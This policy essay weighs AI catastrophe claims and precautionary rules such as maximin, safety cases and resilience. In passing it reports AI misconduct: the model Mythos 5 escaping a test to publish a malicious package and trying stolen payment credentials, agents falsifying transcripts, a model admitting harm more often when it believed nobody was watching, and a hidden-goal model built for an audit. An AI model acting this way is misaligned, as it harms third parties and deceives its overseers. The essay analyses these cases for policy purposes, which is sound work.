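But AI agents are less uniform than a software update. In UK AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, so identical copies with the same task behaved differently. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of its own incidents. Shared flaws make a joint failure possible, but it probably also requires a shared trigger or a way for the agents to communicate. Developers can look for both, and computer security has partial solutions to the long-standing problem of keeping agents apart.

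### Failures that people can't undo

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far outside its limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what it does. It proposes a scale of warning levels from 0, where nobody has seen any sign of trouble, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research, and the higher levels depend mainly on how often trouble occurs in everyday use. The break-ins of 2026 are hard to place on this scale because they started as tests and ended in other people's computers. They were far below level 5, since people were able to end every run.

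An operator might lose that ability in several ways. For example, a system could copy itself to machines its makers don't control. Mythos 5 took a small first step in that direction when it needed an email address to publish its malicious package. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, and when that failed it found a free email service. Obtaining and keeping enough specialised hardware to run a leading model would be far harder, and the hardware's owners would probably notice.

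People might also depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. A hospital that distrusts its patient records software still can't shut it down for a month. This is a slower route to losing control, but it seems more likely than escape because companies and governments would take most of the steps themselves.

Some harm is also irreversible even when people regain control of the system. If an AI helps design a pathogen that is then released, shutting down the AI won't keep the pathogen from spreading. The outbreak could be a terrible disaster without any lasting loss of control over AI.

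Of the four premises, this one has the least evidence behind it. The crashed Windows computers were a nuisance to repair, but most were working again within about ten days. Extinction would also take more than a system that people couldn't switch off, since such a system might do only minor harm, such as making payroll errors. It would have to pursue its aims to the point of disempowering everyone, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, or someone would have to direct it to do so. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 suggests that today's models have aims of that kind.

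### Warning signs that come early, or not at all

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to grow more dangerous gradually, a view they call the continuity hypothesis. If they are right, warning signs will appear while the harm is still small. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect loss of control to develop gradually. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast their position with a common view in AI safety that agents will learn to reason covertly as they become more capable. If that view is right, people will see fewer warning signs just as the danger becomes serious.

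The record so far favours continuity. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, and the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified were easy to spot. One small hint of discontinuity came from Mythos 5. When researchers questioned it about its actions, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

This record includes only the deceptions people have found, so the known cases would all be clumsy even if some models were already hiding their misbehaviour well. But anyone who believes in hidden danger has to do more than point this out. If they treat clumsy failures as evidence that models are dangerous, and an absence of failures as evidence that models have learned to hide, then no result could count against their theory, and a critical rationalist would not take it seriously.

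Evidence could count against either view. It would count against the continuity hypothesis if the first serious accident came from a kind of failure nobody had seen in a milder form, or if investigators found that a model had concealed something important for a long time. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for months, but it isn't such a case because the model had concealed nothing.

The opposing view would be weakened if auditors kept finding deliberately hidden faults as models improved. In an exercise Anthropic described in March 2025, its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. That model was much weaker than today's, so the exercise would be worth repeating with each new generation. Developers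 can also search their old transcripts again with better tools. If later searches keep finding nothing that earlier ones missed, the idea that models are already hiding a great deal will become less and less plausible.

Even if continuity is right, a warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. The Tacoma Narrows bridge rippled up and down in the wind from the beginning, but nobody had seen it twist until the morning it fell, and the twisting destroyed it in about an hour. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, had been studying the ripples on a scale model. Five days before the collapse, he recommended cutting holes in the sides of the deck or fitting panels to deflect the wind. The authorities were still arranging the work when the bridge fell.

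## Deciding what to do without expected value

The officials in charge of the Tacoma Narrows bridge had a warning, but nobody could tell them how likely the bridge was to fall. In that situation, many people who worry about AI would assign a subjective probability, multiply it by what is at stake, and act on the result. This method can justify almost any action when the stakes include everyone who might ever live.

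### A tiny chance of an enormous future

Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and that a billion people are alive at any time, each for about a century. The number of future lives is:

10^9 years × 10^9 people ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^16

The philosopher Dylan Balfour uses this figure, ten quadrillion, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. If a project has one chance in ten billion of preventing extinction, it saves an expected 10^16 ÷ 10^10, or one million, lives. A government that went by expected lives saved would prefer it to a vaccine certain to save 900,000 people, even though the project would almost certainly achieve nothing.

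Sums like this appeal to some longtermists, people who are particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a similar sum leads Pascal to give his wallet to an unarmed mugger. Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days, with no upper limit. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger will keep his promise, so he expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one.

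Earlier in the conversation Pascal had resisted a smaller offer. He thought there might be one chance in 1,000 of getting back ten times his money, but when the mugger offered 2,000 times as much, Pascal thought the chance much lower. If he had kept lowering his credence as fast as the promises grew, no promise would have been big enough to persuade him. He could also have capped how much value he would count, but he would then have to treat extra lives above the cap as worth almost nothing. Anyone who rejects the Bayesian premise can more simply refuse to name a credence when there is no evidence for one.

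Most people who fear an AI catastrophe don't base their concern on a tiny probability of enormous stakes, as in Pascal's wager. Carlsmith's estimate is 5%, and a 5% chance of losing everyone now alive would alarm even someone who cared nothing about future generations. Tiny probabilities usually come in later, when someone asks how much a single grant or researcher reduces the risk.

### Counting only people now alive

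In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley, the philosopher who disputed the coherence theorems, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They think the longtermist argument would require too much of governments, such as paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or building underground colonies whose residents never leave, and that voters wouldn't accept the taxes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution, would require people to sacrifice much less.

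Agencies start from what people will pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that sum as its official "value of a statistical life" for 2025 in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. WorldAtlas' *How Many People Are In The US?* uses Census Bureau estimates to put the US population at 341.8 million in July 2025.

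Suppose that a safety programme removes a one in 1,000 risk of a global catastrophe over the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population of just under nine billion, so they give each American at least a five in nine chance of dying in it. The programme is then worth:

1/1,000 × 5/9 × 341.8 million × $14.2 million ≈ $2.7 trillion

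Agencies give future benefits less weight than present ones. If all the benefit came after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year would cut it to about $1.4 trillion. Shulman and Thornley, who used an older population figure and a value of only $7 million per life, got $646 billion. They expected a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and thought the measures would reduce the risk by at least one in 1,000.

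This still needs a probability, but a rough one may be enough. With the newer figures, the $400 billion is worth spending if it reduces the risk by more than about one in 3,400. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of that, which would be worth spending for a reduction of about one in 140,000. Someone who thinks the entire risk from AI is one in a million would reject even the $10 billion, and someone who thinks nobody can estimate such a risk can't say whether the spending is worthwhile. The calculation covers only the money spent. If a regulation made Americans $400 billion poorer by delaying useful products, that loss would also have to count as a cost.

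Shulman and Thornley's argument about pandemics is a better one for sceptics. By one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly chance of about 1% is based on past events rather than on forecasts of something unprecedented. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, but there may soon be one of break-ins and fraud involving AI, which an agency could use to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

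### Choosing by the worst case

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks what regulators should do about this kind of uncertainty, and gives as an example the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

Some decisions can be made without estimating the expected benefit. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits will be somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The same is probably true of checking that a test environment has no internet connection.

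For harder cases, one well-known rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take B. But maximin would also have people give up a fortune to avoid a slightly worse bad day, so Gardiner, building on John Rawls, restricts it to cases that meet four conditions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets them out, they are roughly these:

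- Nobody can say reliably how likely the outcomes are.
- The people choosing care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
- The outcomes are realistic.

The realism condition rules out Pascal's mugger. Hopster, discussing how plausible a catastrophe must be before it justifies precautions, notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this condition an "anti-paranoia requirement". A catastrophe with a known mechanism or a close precedent can be plausible even if nobody has a probability for it. An AI agent damaging a power grid easily meets the condition, since agents have already broken into real systems. An AI disempowering everybody is a harder case, because some of the steps towards it are still conjecture.

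The condition about gains is harder to meet. People care a lot about what AI might do for medicine or for their incomes, so a permanent ban doesn't meet it. An outside inspection that delays a model by a month gives up much less and may well meet it. People therefore can't use Gardiner's conditions to settle whether AI as a whole calls for precaution, but they can use them to help judge individual measures.

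Sunstein gives other reasons to use maximin sparingly. He imagines a society that faces several possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on eliminating one catastrophe, it will have nothing left for the dangers that are almost certain. He also points out that earlier writers recommended maximin for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date. In *Maximin* (2020), he had called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive in a few kinds of case. He still thinks strong protection against a possible catastrophe is reasonable when the probabilities are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

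### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret takes lost benefits more seriously. The regret of an option is the difference between how it turns out and the best result that any available option would have had in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here a government decides whether to let a company release a model, with invented values for each outcome:

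| | The model is sound | The model has a serious fault | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it | 100 (regret 0) | −20 (regret 20) | 20 |
| Withhold it | 0 (regret 100) | 0 (regret 0) | 100 |

Maximin favors withholding the model, because a worst case of 0 is better than −20. Minimax regret favors releasing it, because a maximum regret of 20 is smaller than 100. If the fault could do damage worth 500 instead of 20, both rules would favor withholding it.

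Minimax regret requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another, which is awkward when one of them is extinction. Maximin only requires ranking the outcomes. With two options and two possible states of the world, minimax regret also always gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely and maximising expected value. In the table, the expected value on that assumption is (100 − 20) ÷ 2 = 40 for releasing the model and 0 for withholding it. Nobody had any reason to think the chance of a fault was 50%, and Sunstein calls that sort of assumption essentially arbitrary. The two methods can disagree when there are more options or states, but anyone who chose minimax regret to avoid probabilities should still be wary.

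### Making the builder show that it is safe

Courts often have to decide without knowing what happened. They give one side the burden of proof, and that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator can do the same with a new technology. Either critics must show that it is dangerous before anyone can restrict it, or its makers must show that it is safe before they can sell it.

The makers only have to show safety to some standard, as a prosecutor has to prove guilt, which answers the common objection that nobody can prove anything perfectly safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further advantage, which is that having to show a product is safe gives a company a reason to look for problems. If the company may sell the product until someone proves harm, it may be better off not looking.

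Thalidomide shows how much the burden of proof matters. When an American company applied to sell the drug in 1960, the law let an application take effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept sending the application back because its evidence of safety was too weak. She didn't know that the drug caused birth defects, and she didn't need to estimate the probability that it did. In other countries, the drug harmed more than 10,000 babies. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

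Aircraft makers must show a regulator that a design meets its safety requirements before airlines can carry passengers in it. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must submit an analysis of what would happen if, for example, a cooling pipe broke, and show that the plant could withstand it.

In several industries, the builder writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use, with evidence for each step. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. The inquiry recommended that operators work out what could go wrong on their own platforms instead of ticking off a list of rules.

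A safety case for one of the 2026 cybersecurity tests might have begun with the claim that the model could not harm outsiders. The developer would then have needed to show that the test environment had no route to the internet, and that someone would notice and stop the run if it did. A reviewer who asked for evidence that there was no route might well have found the faulty configuration. For a model on general release, the developer could argue that it lacks the ability to do great damage, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Trustworthiness is the hardest of these to support, because clean test runs can't rule out rare failures.

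Safety cases can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The companies and officials responsible had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. The official review found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Boeing's analysis of its 737 MAX assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a faulty control system within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf.

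The effect of the requirement also depends on the standard developers must meet. Making them match aviation's figure for catastrophic failures would currently amount to a ban on almost all releases, while making them only submit a document would achieve little. Under one compromise in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics must produce some evidence that an activity could do serious harm, and those carrying it out must then supply the information needed to judge it. Critics of AI companies can now use the companies' own incident reports as that evidence.

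### When caution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong demand for precaution is paralysing, because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If a company releases it, criminals may use it against hospitals. If the company holds it back, the hospitals may not find the flaws in their software before someone else does. A rule against any option that might lead to disaster would forbid both releasing the model and holding it back.

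The objection defeats the strong version of the precautionary principle, but other versions survive it. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency requirement, under which a precaution is acceptable only if the same principle, applied with the same standard of evidence, doesn't also rule it out. Sealing a test environment meets this requirement because nobody has good evidence that it causes disasters. A worldwide halt to AI might not meet it if there were equally good evidence that people would die for lack of medicines that AI could have helped find.

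In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson identifies a related mistake in debates about nanotechnology. Opponents wanted to stop it because it could lead to disaster, and enthusiasts wanted to continue because it could solve many of humanity's problems. He calls both "mere possibility arguments" because they draw a conclusion only from the fact that something could happen. AI might exterminate us, but it might also invent a vaccine against a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. As long as both are mere possibilities, neither gives anyone a reason to act.

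Hansson's remedy is to look for the opposite possibility and then check whether science supports one better than the other. There is now evidence for some of the dangers from AI. Models have attacked strangers' computers, and companies have skipped precautions they knew about. Some benefits are well established too, such as better hurricane forecasts. The extinction claim and promises that superintelligence will cure every disease still rely more heavily on what might happen.

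### Liberty and resilience

Restrictions also limit people who have done nothing wrong. In May 2026, two months before the break-ins at real organisations, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute on when governments should go beyond ordinary policy. They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that people expect but haven't yet seen, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency order. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be, and that it should be stronger still when a less restrictive measure would work.

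Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing before release low on this scale and regard export controls on chips as modest. They place licences for new models and restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, much higher. They fear that such controls would have to keep growing, since AI won't be the last digital technology that criminals can misuse, and they ask supporters of the controls to say in advance where they would stop.

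Their best precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted its export, proposed that companies build in a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Officials reasonably worried that criminals would use it. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, and suppressing it would have made everyone less safe.

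Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. The internet became safer after the first destructive worms because companies improved their browsers and operating systems, released fixes faster, and paid people to report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and small public agencies strengthen their defences with AI tools in the same way. Restricting access to AI depends on a single barrier, which could fail if someone discovered how to train powerful models cheaply. A society that had relied on that barrier would then have few other defences.

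This is a strong case against relying on restrictions alone, at least for misuse, but a weaker one against rules for developers' own conduct. When a company's model breaks into someone's computer during the company's test, the harm has already happened and the company is directly responsible for the model. A law that then required sealed test environments would have none of the three features, so it would be ordinary regulation by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria.

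Resilience also works best when people can recover from the harm. A hospital can restore its records from backups after an attack, but backups won't help a government regain power over institutions that have stopped obeying it. Resilience takes money and cooperation from many organisations, so a badly governed country may not achieve it. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if policymakers neglect resilience now, they may have to fall back on harsher and less effective measures later.

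### Which measures need which conclusion

The economist Alan Randall suggests matching the strength of a remedy to the evidence and the seriousness of the threat, rather than applying one rule to every precaution. He would also accept weaker evidence for a remedy likely to produce more evidence. That favours incident reporting, which would be useful even to a sceptic who expects the reports to show nothing alarming.

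The table applies this idea to some of the measures that people propose for AI.

| Measure | Weakest conclusion that supports it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Serious harm | Costs little and shows whether the danger is growing |
| Liability for damage | Serious harm | Makes careless companies pay for the harm they cause |
| Outside testing and audits | Serious harm | Costs little compared with a major accident |
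| Withdrawing one faulty model | Serious harm | Leaves other models in use |
| Pausing work on more capable models everywhere | Loss of control | People might not be able to correct the mistake afterwards |
| Permanent ban | Extinction | Gives up all the later benefits |

The serious-harm claim alone is enough to justify measures that are normal for dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on both sides of the argument already support transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers. People can support these measures without believing that an AI could take over or agreeing on a probability.

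Withdrawing a model can be drastic, but it doesn't require a stronger claim about the danger than a milder measure would. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. Two similar crashes and a suspected common cause were enough for regulators to act. The public lost little because passengers flew in other aircraft.

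A pause on all more capable models would restrict companies whose systems haven't failed and delay benefits for everyone. If people could always correct a dangerous system after its first serious accident, it would usually be better to wait for evidence and fix the particular fault. But if people may lose control of a system, they can't count on being able to correct it. Even then, the possibility of losing control is a reason for a pause only if there is a credible way for it to happen and a pause would make it less likely. A pause might not make it less likely if careless companies ignored it.

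Justifying a permanent ban would require something close to the extinction claim, because the ban would give up whatever good advanced AI might have done. Some people who call for a ban want it to end once developers can make an adequate safety case. That is a long pause with the burden of proof on developers, and the loss-of-control claim could be enough to justify it.

Governments can also prepare for a pause before deciding whether they need one. For example, they could work out how inspectors would verify that large training runs had stopped, and agree on what evidence would trigger a pause. Preparing would cost far less than pausing, and someone who accepts only the serious-harm claim could support it as insurance.
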